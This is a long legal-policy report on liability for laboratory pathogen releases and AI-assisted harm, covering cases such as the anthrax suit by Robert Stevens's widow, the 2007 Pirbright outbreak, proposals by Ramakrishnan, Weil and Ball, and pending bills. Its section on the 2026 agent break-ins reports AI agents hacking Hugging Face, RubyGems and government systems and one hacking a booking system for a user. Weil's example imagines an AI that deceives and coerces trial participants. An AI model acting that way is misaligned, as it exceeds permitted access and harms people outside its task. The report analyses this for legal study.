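The Florida court held that a laboratory handling dangerous pathogens owes the public a duty of reasonable care to prevent their theft. In *United States of America v. Stevens*, Justice Anstead (2008) applied an existing rule that anyone whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" must act with reasonable care, and that the duty grows with the risk. Another person's crime does not necessarily end that duty. Florida judges had already allowed a British tourist to sue a car-rental company after criminals attacked the tourist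 in a car whose number plate marked it as a rental. According to the complaint in *Stevens*, samples of anthrax, hantavirus and Ebola virus had been going missing from the army laboratory since 1992, so theft was at least as foreseeable as the attack on the tourist.

The government also argued that Stevens was really complaining about a failure to act, for which the law imposes liability less readily. Anstead disagreed, because the laboratories had chosen to work with anthrax and, if the allegations were true, had left the public worse off by failing to secure it. The ruling covers only negligence. Stevens had conceded that she could not bring a strict liability claim against the government, and the statute she sued under requires a negligent or wrongful act by an employee.

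Anstead stressed that a duty only allows a suit to proceed, and that Stevens still had to prove that a breach of it killed her husband. The Eleventh Circuit's *Stevens v. Battelle Memorial Institute* (2009) then sent the case back to the trial court. *Government Settles Anthrax Suit for $2.5 Million* (Wiser, Gordon and Engelberg, 2011) reports that the government settled in 2011, shortly before the judge was due to decide whether the case should go to trial. The family had sued for $50 million, according to PBS's *$50 Million Anthrax Lawsuit Settled* (2011), so the $2.5 million settlement was 5% of its claim. The government admitted no fault, and the family's lawyers had to return all the protected documents they had obtained about the laboratory. When the settlement became public, no other suit on behalf of the 22 people who fell ill had got as far.

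If the client in the running example is malicious, the contract laboratory could not defend itself in Florida simply by pointing to his crime. It chose to handle the pathogen, and it should have foreseen that someone might steal a sample. But it would be liable only for harm that a reasonable laboratory would have prevented, and a client who lied convincingly about his work might deceive a reasonable laboratory too. The DNA supplier handled only an ingredient, and the AI developer handled no biological material. The suits against AI companies address the separate question of whether a developer owes strangers a similar duty.

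### Proving where a pathogen came from

A claimant has to trace the pathogen to a laboratory, and then usually to a person or a careless act inside it. The first step was unusually easy in the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak. Scientists identified the strain within about a day of confirming the disease, and Pirbright was the only known place in the United Kingdom that held it. The Institute for Animal Health identified the strain itself, even though the result implicated its own site. A laboratory that fears a lawsuit, or a government that fears embarrassment, may be less willing to help trace a pathogen.

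Even then the farmers could not say which organisation was at fault. The solicitors for the Institute and Merial wrote that each defendant believed any liability lay with one of the others. The defendants paid the seven farmers jointly, which let them avoid deciding who was liable. They might have been less willing to do so if the payment had been in the billions, and the developer, supplier and laboratory in the running example would have the same reason to blame one another.

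Tracing the anthrax took much longer. Genetic tests linked the spores in the letters to a flask controlled by Bruce Ivins, an army researcher who killed himself in 2008. The FBI concluded from circumstantial evidence that he was the killer. Wiser and colleagues report that as many as 219 people had access to spores distributed from that flask. In 2011 the Justice Department lawyers defending the Stevens suit stated in court that Ivins's containment laboratory lacked the specialised equipment needed to make the anthrax in the letters. The FBI and the department's criminal division objected, and the lawyers filed ten corrections.

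Stevens did not strictly need to identify the killer. Her lawyers wavered over whether to accept that it was Ivins, and argued that security was lax enough for a tiny sample to have left the building in many ways. But if nobody knows who took the sample, or how, it is hard to show which lock or background check would have stopped them.

Accusing the wrong person can be expensive. Investigators had earlier named Steven Hatfill, another former army scientist, as a "person of interest". He sued over leaks to reporters and settled for $5.8 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Scientist to Get $5.8M Settlement from DOJ in Anthrax Case*. That is more than twice what the Stevens family received for Robert Stevens's death.

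Years of investigation have not settled the origin of COVID-19. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that the virus more likely came from research than from nature, while some other American agencies leaned toward a natural origin. A civil court can decide a case without certainty, but it needs evidence both sides can examine. An intelligence assessment may rest on sources a government will not disclose.

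An engineered pathogen might be easier to trace than the COVID-19 virus. If its genome contains a sequence that the client ordered, the DNA supplier's records could connect the outbreak to him, and the developer's logs might show what he was planning. This evidence still wouldn't settle whether the laboratory let the pathogen out or the client took it. The records also have to exist, and the victims have to know which companies to ask. A client who split his order among several suppliers, or used a downloaded model on his own computer, would leave much less evidence.

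### Missouri's judgment against China

In April 2020 the state of Missouri sued China, its Communist Party and several public bodies, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It alleged that they had let COVID-19 spread, concealed the danger and hoarded masks and other protective equipment. The main obstacle was the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which bars suits against foreign states in American courts unless an exception applies. One exception covers certain torts, but it excludes decisions that involve official discretion, and courts have generally required the whole tort to take place in the United States. Another covers commercial activity abroad that has a direct effect in the United States.

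A federal trial judge dismissed the whole case in 2022. In January 2024 a federal appeals court revived only the claim that China had bought up protective equipment while hiding how much the world would need. The court let that claim proceed because buying and selling masks is a commercial activity. The claims over the release and spread of the virus remained dismissed.

China did not appear to defend the hoarding claim, and in March 2025 the trial judge entered a default judgment for about $24.5 billion. The statute required Missouri to support its claim with evidence even though nobody opposed it. The judge accepted damages of roughly $8.2 billion, nearly all for lost past and future tax revenue, then tripled them under federal antitrust law, which deals with monopolies. Antitrust law also compensates the kind of financial loss that the English farmers could not recover in tort. No court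 decided whether the virus came from a laboratory, and none of the $24.5 billion was awarded for its release.

Missouri had collected nothing by the end of 2025. Its attorney general was then asking the State Department to deliver formal notice of the judgment to China, which the statute requires before a court can order the seizure of assets. Even then, Missouri can generally seize only property used commercially in the United States, and the assets of companies owned by the Chinese state are usually excluded because those companies count as separate from the state. In December 2025 Missouri announced that the city of Wuhan, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had sued it in a Wuhan court for about $50 billion.

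Victims in the running example might do better than Missouri if the contract laboratory belonged to a foreign state. Selling services to outside clients is a commercial activity, so they could argue that the commercial exception to state immunity covers the release itself. A government institute doing its own research would have a much stronger claim to immunity. Either way, the victims would still need to find assets a court could seize, or persuade a court in the laboratory's own country to enforce the judgment.

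### Immunity for the makers of vaccines

Congress has blocked some pandemic lawsuits. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the health secretary declare an emergency to protect those who make, distribute or administer countermeasures such as vaccines, drugs and tests. People injured by a countermeasure cannot sue them for negligence or under strict liability. They can sue only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. The COVID-19 declaration dates from March 2020 and now runs to the end of 2029.

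The case for immunity is that, without it, a company asked to supply hundreds of millions of people quickly might refuse. A rare side effect could produce thousands of claims, while the company would capture only a small part of the benefit of ending a pandemic. Liability would then discourage an activity that society wants more of.

Injured people can apply instead to a government fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. It covers medical bills and lost earnings that no other source has paid, and pays a death benefit to survivors, but pays nothing for pain and suffering. Applicants generally must apply within a year of receiving the countermeasure, and must show with strong medical evidence that it caused a serious injury. By the middle of 2024, more than three years after mass vaccination began, the fund had received more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 countermeasures and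 had paid about a dozen, for well under $1 million in total. Some of the rest were late or lacked medical records, and most were still waiting for a decision. The low rate of payment does not show that the fund wrongly rejected people, since many illnesses after a vaccination have other causes.

The fund does not compensate people who catch the disease itself. If the client in the running example were developing a vaccine under such a declaration, a volunteer injured by the vaccine would have to apply to the fund. A neighbour who caught an escaped virus could probably still sue, because the harm would not have come from the use of a countermeasure. The Act's definition of a manufacturer includes suppliers of services and research tools used to design a countermeasure, so an AI developer whose model helped design the vaccine could argue that it shares the immunity.

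### Whether laboratories became more careful

Liability worked best for the seven farmers whose herds were culled, because they had lost property they could count and everyone knew which site the virus had come from. The Institute and Merial offered them full compensation within nine months of the first letter from their solicitors. But the threat of such claims had not made Pirbright safe. Although *Weller* had established forty years earlier that a laboratory there might have to pay cattle owners, Anderson found poor containment, risky working practices and such bad communication between the Institute and its tenant that nobody managed the risks of the site as a whole.

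Part of the explanation may be who would have paid. The Institute was a charity that depended largely on government money, so taxpayers would have borne most of any judgment against it. Merial was part of a business with more than $2 billion in annual sales and could easily have paid for the losses at eight infected premises, but under *Weller* it did not have to pay for the much larger losses elsewhere.

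Regulation had also failed. Defra's inspector knew that live virus was probably reaching the drains, and relied on a chemical treatment plant at the end of the system to kill it. The unreliable heat treatment plant had been out of service since 2003. The maximum fine for breaching a licence was £5,000. Defra was also the Pirbright laboratory's largest source of income, which may have made it poorly placed to regulate the site.

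The government's power to suspend a licence had a more visible effect. Merial could not resume production until it met new conditions, including improvements to the drains. The government renewed its licence on 6 November 2007. On 12 November the farmers' solicitors sent both organisations their first letter threatening to sue. On 19 November a faulty valve at Merial's plant released live virus again, but this time the improved drains contained it. The Institute said that nobody had told it Merial was back in production, although the licence required the two to agree on how to share information. The government suspended the licence again until February 2008, so Merial was out of production for about six months in total.

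A week is too short to judge whether the threat of a lawsuit would have changed anyone's habits. But the licence required the drains that stopped a second outbreak, and the government later accepted all 26 of the review's main recommendations, according to Farmers Weekly's *Government accepts foot-and-mouth criticism*. Public rules also came first after the anthrax letters. Congress tightened controls on who may hold dangerous pathogens in 2002, six years before Florida's supreme court decided that a laboratory owed Robert Stevens any duty.

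## Suing AI developers for what users and agents do

Maureen Stevens could sue over her husband's death from anthrax because the laboratories had chosen to handle anthrax. An AI developer handles no pathogens, so if its model helped the client in the running example start an outbreak, the victims would have to persuade a court that the developer should pay for what a customer did with the model's answers. They would probably sue for negligence. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan finds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that no other kind of tort liability clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

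To win, a claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

### The elements of a claim

Duty may be the easiest element for people who fall ill to prove. American courts generally expect anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury to take reasonable care, and developers have described this risk themselves. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one model had reached that threshold, as Ramakrishnan notes. Having published these reports, OpenAI would struggle to argue in court that biological misuse was unforeseeable.

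A developer might reply that its model only supplied information. In 1991 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after readers ate poisonous mushrooms. But in 1997 another appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. That publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it intended the book to help criminals. A developer that bans work on biological weapons has no such intent. But it answers each user separately and can refuse, which a book publisher cannot do.

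Breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have done. The victims might argue that the developer should have tested the model for longer, blocked the client's questions or noticed a pattern in them. This is hard to prove while the industry's safety norms are still emerging, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* points out. The developer could show that its rivals took no more care. American judges treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but they can still find that the whole industry has been careless.

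The first question about causation is whether the outbreak would have happened without the model's help. Current statistics on uplift cannot show this, but a saved conversation might. The second is whether the client's crime relieves the developer of responsibility. Traditionally, a deliberate crime by someone else breaks the chain of causation, but many courts make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a man who lends a gun to someone he knows is violent cannot escape liability by pointing out that the borrower fired it. Developers build biological safeguards to stop people like the client, so his crime would be a weak excuse for a developer that carelessly left them out.

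But courts do not apply the exception uniformly. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, told US senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI. The victims would have an easier case if the client were an honest researcher who had misjudged the danger, because no one would have committed a deliberate crime between the model's advice and the outbreak.

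Victims who prove all this may still recover only part of their loss. Many American states make a negligent defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. If a jury assigned 90% of the fault to a client with no money and 10% to the developer, the victims would collect a tenth of their damages. American courts also restrict claims for pure economic loss, much as the English court did in *Weller*.

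Damages come too late for anyone who has died. Kang (2026) asks in Law360, a legal news service, whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. A claimant in a US federal court must show a concrete and imminent injury of their own, which is difficult when the threat is a small chance of a pandemic that endangers everyone.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Most scholars of AI liability would replace negligence with a stricter standard. One proposal is strict liability, which courts already apply to blasting with explosives. Ramakrishnan objects that a developer captures only part of the good its model does, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might withhold abilities that benefit society on balance. Under negligence, a court can weigh those benefits when it decides what precautions were reasonable.

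This flexibility has the drawback Shavell identified. A careful developer leaves the remaining risk with the public and may release more dangerous models than it should. Ramakrishnan's objection is also weaker if strict liability covers only biological catastrophes. A developer could respond by restricting its model's help with virology while continuing to sell its help with software. Vaccine research would suffer, but most of the model's other benefits would survive.

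Product liability makes commercial suppliers pay for injuries caused by defective products. An AI model may not count as a product, since no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if it does, product liability wouldn't cover cases in which the developer sold nothing. Ramakrishnan's examples include stolen models, models used only in-house, and many openly released models. Negligence can cover all of these cases, as well as those in which a developer carelessly gives a dangerous customer access to a model that has no defect.

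He also thinks product liability focuses a jury on the finished product and its consumers rather than on the developer's procedures and everyone else the product affects. In the running example, the client is the consumer, and if he is malicious, a model that helped him did exactly what he wanted. The carelessness, if there was any, may lie in how the developer vetted him or monitored his account.

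Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. Some scholars would hold developers liable for their models in the same way. Ramakrishnan sees serious conceptual problems with this. Before a court can find a model negligent, it must decide what a reasonable model would have done, and it could compare the model with a careful person, an average person or a rival company's software. The rule would also do little about misuse, because a malicious user commits the wrong himself and does not work for the developer.

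Ramakrishnan would instead have judges extend negligence. At present a developer generally owes no duty to protect people from purely financial or emotional harm, so a consumer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent might have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan would recognise a duty where the model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon in a way that would count as knowing assistance from a person, a healthy restaurant owner who lost a year's income in the resulting pandemic might be able to sue the developer. The court would then face the same flood of claims that led English judges to exclude such losses.

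His other reform would make carelessness easier to prove. When a model has plainly malfunctioned, he would let a jury infer carelessness from its behaviour, without expert evidence about how the developer built it. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. A chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide has clearly malfunctioned. So, probably, has a model that openly coaches the client through work its developer trained it to refuse. But if the client asked a series of questions that legitimate scientists also ask, the answers would not reveal a malfunction, and the victims would need evidence from inside the company.

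The need for such evidence creates a problem that Ramakrishnan does not think better liability rules can solve. If a developer tests how much its model helps novices with biology and records a worrying result, a claimant may later show that record to a jury. Liability therefore gives developers a reason to test and publish less, although society relies heavily on them to find these risks. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check what developers are investigating before any harm occurs.

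### The arguments for stricter and narrower liability

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, prefers strict liability. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies keep their decisions about design, training and safety secret. It also objects to contracts that shift responsibility from developers to smaller firms. Its model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models.

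Under such a law, victims of a pandemic would not have to prove that the developer breached a duty of care. They would still have to prove that the model caused the pandemic, and the developer still could not pay for all the harm. Because the developer could not pay in full, strict liability might even induce less care than negligence would, as in the earlier example where a $2 billion precaution was worth buying only under negligence.

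Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, would narrow tort liability. He argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that American software flourished partly because its makers could disclaim liability by contract. He expects courts to start holding AI developers liable even if legislatures do nothing, and fears the lawsuits will be expensive and unpredictable. One compromise he would accept is a negligence rule that protects any company from suit if it follows recognised best practices. Another is a central regulator, in return for immunity or firm limits on liability.

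His more ambitious idea is to have AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent. A developer might cover millions of dollars of possible losses for a florist but offer a hospital less generous terms. The contract could also compensate outsiders, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. Developers that took part would be immune from tort claims.

A commenter on the essay replies that the important dispute is between a careless developer and a stranger who has no contract with it. Of the two, only the developer could have made the model safer. What the stranger would accept in a negotiation also depends on what she could claim in tort if the negotiation failed. Ball's provision for outsiders is only a partial answer, because a developer and its customer have little reason to offer generous terms to people outside their contract.

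Ball himself says his contracts would not suit "an accidental pandemic caused by a pharmaceutical company's research with an AI scientist". He thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent extreme losses, which managers tend to ignore. For such risks he suggests collective insurance or technical standards. So although he and Ramakrishnan disagree about ordinary accidents, neither would rely on lawsuits alone to prevent a catastrophe. Ball's draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), combines transparency requirements with provisions to "clarify and reinforce the common law", the rules that judges make through their decisions.

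### Character.AI and Tumbler Ridge

The best-known suit against an AI developer concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's operator and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's complaint was about its design and not the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the decision as one of several in which courts have begun to apply product liability to AI.

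In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. For victims of biological misuse, the ruling is mainly evidence that a judge may let a claim about a model's design proceed. It doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a user's suicide rather than a user's crime against a stranger.

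A suit filed in California in December 2025, *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, comes closer to the biological case. According to the complaint, ChatGPT endorsed a mentally ill man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and he killed her. The victim was not the user, and the direct cause of her death was the user's crime. If a court held OpenAI liable on those facts, victims of the malicious client could cite the decision. They would still have to persuade the court that it should apply to a chatbot that did not encourage a crime but answered technical questions from a man who had already decided to commit it.

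In the suit over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the province alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had failed to alert the police to threats made on its platform before the attack, NTI reports. Common-law courts are reluctant to hold anyone liable for failing to prevent another person's crime, but there are exceptions. A 1976 California decision, for instance, requires a psychotherapist to take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient has threatened.

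A duty to warn could matter a great deal in the running example, where only the developer can read the client's conversations. But a therapist knows her patient and can often name the intended victim, while a developer has millions of users and knows most of them only from what they type. The client may also never make a threat. A law that punished developers only for ignoring threats they had noticed would also give them a reason not to look. A decision for British Columbia would make it easier to argue that a developer must report a user who declares that he wants to start an epidemic. It would do much less to support a duty to report a user whose questions merely look odd, and courts outside Canada would not have to follow it.

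### The agent break-ins of 2026

In 2026 AI agents entered organisations' computer systems without permission. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, describes several cases. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had compromised part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attributed the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model. RubyGems, a registry of software that programmers reuse, had to stop accepting new accounts in May after an attack that independent researchers later linked to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it was investigating. Agents also targeted an Australian government website that held health information, and reportedly made attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

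Even the Hugging Face intrusion could be hard to sue over, though it is a simpler case than a pandemic. OpenAI admitted that its own agents were responsible, no outside criminal had instructed them, and the company could afford to pay damages. Product liability would fit badly because OpenAI had never sold the model mainly responsible, which is the gap Ramakrishnan identified. A negligence claim would also have trouble if the victim's loss was mostly the cost of investigating and securing its systems. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims sue, but it generally requires intentional access, and a developer can say it never intended its agents to break in.

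OpenAI could not escape liability in California just by saying that the agents had acted on their own, because the state has enacted a law that bars developers and users from raising an AI system's autonomy as a defence. A claimant must still prove the rest of the case. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, supporters of the bill argued that companies should not be able to blame the AI for harm. Industry groups opposed it as premature and likely to stifle innovation.

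It is unclear whether any of the organisations sued or received compensation. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios, which may lead to claims under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force, told developers to report incidents immediately and repair the harm. It threatened unspecified consequences.

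A victim who loses little from an intrusion may reasonably decide that suing a large technology company is not worth the trouble. Even a successful claim would recover only that loss, however much damage the same failure could have done elsewhere. Proposals for punitive damages are meant to account for that potential damage.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer sets the agent's task. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The user had not told it to hack anything, the developer had not chosen the task, and the person who lost her place had no contract with either. Responsibility would be similarly hard to assign, with much more at stake, if a contract laboratory let a developer's agent choose which experiments to run.

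### The American turn to liability

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new AI regulation (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). President Trump has added that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. That would be public enforcement, in which the government rather than an injured person decides whom to pursue.

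A reasonable argument for relying on liability is that negligence law already applies to new technologies and does not require officials to predict which precautions a fast-changing industry will need. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law could push developers towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. He thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they regard AI as socially useful.

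But this argument depends on courts knowing how to apply the law. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak to hold anyone accountable for what agents do. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, said it is unsettled whether developers are responsible for securing their models so that they don't contribute to harm, or whether users share that responsibility.

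Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is less worried about the difficulty of seeing inside a model. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact alone. The same reasoning works well for an agent caught inside someone else's computer. An outbreak provides no such clear evidence of fault, because investigators may have to establish that a laboratory was involved before they can ask whether a model helped.

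The administration's preference also conflicts with another proposal in Washington. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework under which developers would not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools. If Congress adopted that rule without new safety requirements, developers would have no legal responsibility when a malicious person uses a general-purpose model, the case that most worries biosecurity specialists.

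### Bills in Congress

Two proposals in Congress respond directly to the agent break-ins. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the bill was introduced that day. It was still pending in early November.

The bill would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators, the people and companies that run agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking, even if the operator did not intend the intrusion. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed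 to adopt reasonable safeguards. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offenders.

The developer's part of the bill resembles negligence, since it depends on what the company should have known and whether its safeguards were reasonable. The threat of prison could influence executives whose company could never pay for a catastrophe. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a developer whose model helped the client plan his experiment. It could apply if an agent broke into a laboratory's computers and people fell ill as a result, though the offense would be the intrusion.

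Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, for comment before she introduces a bill (Targeted News Service). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by the developers' AI agents. It therefore covers people without a contract, whom Ball's proposal largely leaves out.

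Unlike the Hawley-Murphy bill, the CLAIM Act is not limited to hacking, so it is more likely to cover biological harm. Its reach depends largely on how the final text defines an agent and what link it requires between the agent and the injury. The law would probably cover an AI system that ordered materials and directed an experiment, but it might not cover a chatbot that answered a user's questions while the user did everything else.

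Broader proposals would not depend on that distinction. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems generally and let private parties and attorneys general sue, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A Senate discussion draft from March 2026 would allow claims against developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Either proposal could cover physical injury from a pathogen, but a claimant would still have to connect the developer's model to the outbreak.

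### The European Union's two directives

The European Union has gone further than the United States in making software subject to product liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software and AI systems as products, so Ball's remark that European software liability leaves out AI systems is wrong about this directive. The directive does exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

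The directive also helps claimants with proof. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule is narrower because it helps victims prove only that the developer was careless, not that the carelessness caused their harm.

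A European who caught the disease in the running example could use these rules to seek the developer's records of the client's conversations. She would have to prove that the model was defective because it answered a client who had lied about his purpose, and that this defect contributed to her illness. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and no court has yet decided how well a model must resist deception to meet that standard. If she proved both points, the developer could not reduce its liability to her by blaming the client's crime.

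The directive does not compensate pure economic loss, so a restaurant owner who stayed healthy but lost business in a pandemic would have to seek compensation some other way. The old law let member states cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical products, at no less than €70 million, and the directive removes that option. Such a cap would have been tiny compared with the harm from a pandemic, but even without it, the developer's assets limit how much victims can collect.

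A model that a developer keeps for its own use is not on the market, so people harmed by it would generally have to prove fault under the national law of a member state. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped them by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The rules for fault-based claims therefore still differ between member states.

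## Punitive damages for near misses

The lawsuits described so far would make a developer pay for harm its model had already done, but after a pandemic the developer would run out of money long before it had paid in full. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University Law Center, proposes that courts collect earlier through punitive damages, which they award on top of compensation for the victim's loss to punish or deter. Weil calls an incident a near miss or warning shot when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. After such an incident, the court would charge the developer for the risk of that catastrophe as well as for the harm done.

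Weil's usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and some become seriously ill. The company that deployed the system could not have been confident that the system's misbehaviour would stop there. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

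### Three changes to the law

Weil would first make developers strictly liable, because he thinks courts consider too little when they judge negligence. After a driver hits a pedestrian, for example, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer that took all the standard safety steps would therefore probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew those steps were unlikely to work.

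Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's supreme court took this view of medicines in 2014, saying that a company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan has found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. If he is right, strict liability is less necessary than Weil thinks, though victims would still have to convince a jury that the release was unreasonable.

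Weil's second change would allow punitive damages without the proof of malice or recklessness that American courts now require. He thinks the best reason for punitive damages is that ordinary damages sometimes deter too little, which can be true even when the defendant meant well. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument in the 1990s about injurers who often escape suit, but courts did not adopt it. In episode 28 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024), Weil says nobody should expect judges to follow his advice either, so the change will probably need legislation. When legislatures have changed tort law, they have nearly always limited liability.

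Some claimants might succeed under the current rule. A developer that knew of a grave risk and released the model anyway may have been reckless, and its safety reports could help prove what it knew. The safeguards it added would be evidence that it was not reckless.

The third change is compulsory insurance, and the required amount would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the model could do, and the developer could release it only after buying that much cover or persuading investors to put up the capital. An insurer would then have to examine the risk even if the developer's managers did not believe in it, and the developer would start paying for the risk at release. Weil would use the maximum insurable amount to divide ordinary from punitive damages. He told AXRP that, as he understood it, policies reach about $10 billion at most. If a developer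 showed that it could insure $100 billion, ordinary damages would cover harms up to that amount and punitive damages would cover the risk of anything larger.

### The damages formula

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages S that a particular plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

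N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to collect damages afterwards. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. The last fraction is a weight for how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophe.

Suppose, with illustrative probabilities, that releasing a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic costing $16 trillion. N is then $160 million. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the model contributes to a smaller accident, in which a laboratory worker catches an altered virus that does not spread and suffers $5 million of harm. C<sub>T</sub> is then $500,000. If the accident happens, the worker's loss is ten times C<sub>T</sub>, so with the last fraction set at 1 he receives ten times N, or $1.6 billion, in punitive damages. The developer has a 10% chance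 of paying this, so its expected payment is $160 million, which equals the expected cost of the pandemic.

Weil defines C<sub>T</sub> as expected harm, but then says that estimating it means working out how much harm the system actually did. Using the actual harm of $5 million instead of the expected harm of $500,000 reduces the award to $160 million and the developer's expected payment to $16 million, a tenth of the risk it created. The clinical-trial example has the same problem, because the awards add up to $2 billion, which is enough only if some such incident was certain to happen. To achieve Weil's aim, a court has to use the harm expected at the time of release.

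The weight (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>) is a ratio of two elasticities. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2. E<sub>A</sub> is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms the model might cause.

The 10% chance could instead be split equally between two accidents that each do $5 million of harm. One is the infection, with an elasticity of 0.9, and the other is a chemical burn caused by the model's bad advice, with an elasticity of 0.1, so the average elasticity is 0.5. The infected worker would receive $2.88 billion and the burned worker $320 million, and the developer's expected payment would still be $160 million. These are extraordinary sums for one person's injury, and Weil would allow legislation to send part of the punitive damages to an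 AI safety fund.

When the developer can afford the award, the scheme solves the problem with ordinary liability described earlier. Under ordinary liability, a company with assets of $1 trillion had no reason to spend $2 billion on reducing the chance of a $16 trillion pandemic from 0.3% to 0.2%. If it also faced a 10% chance of a near miss, the precaution would reduce the award from $480 billion to $320 billion and the company's expected payment by $16 billion, so the company would buy it.

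### Near misses in biology

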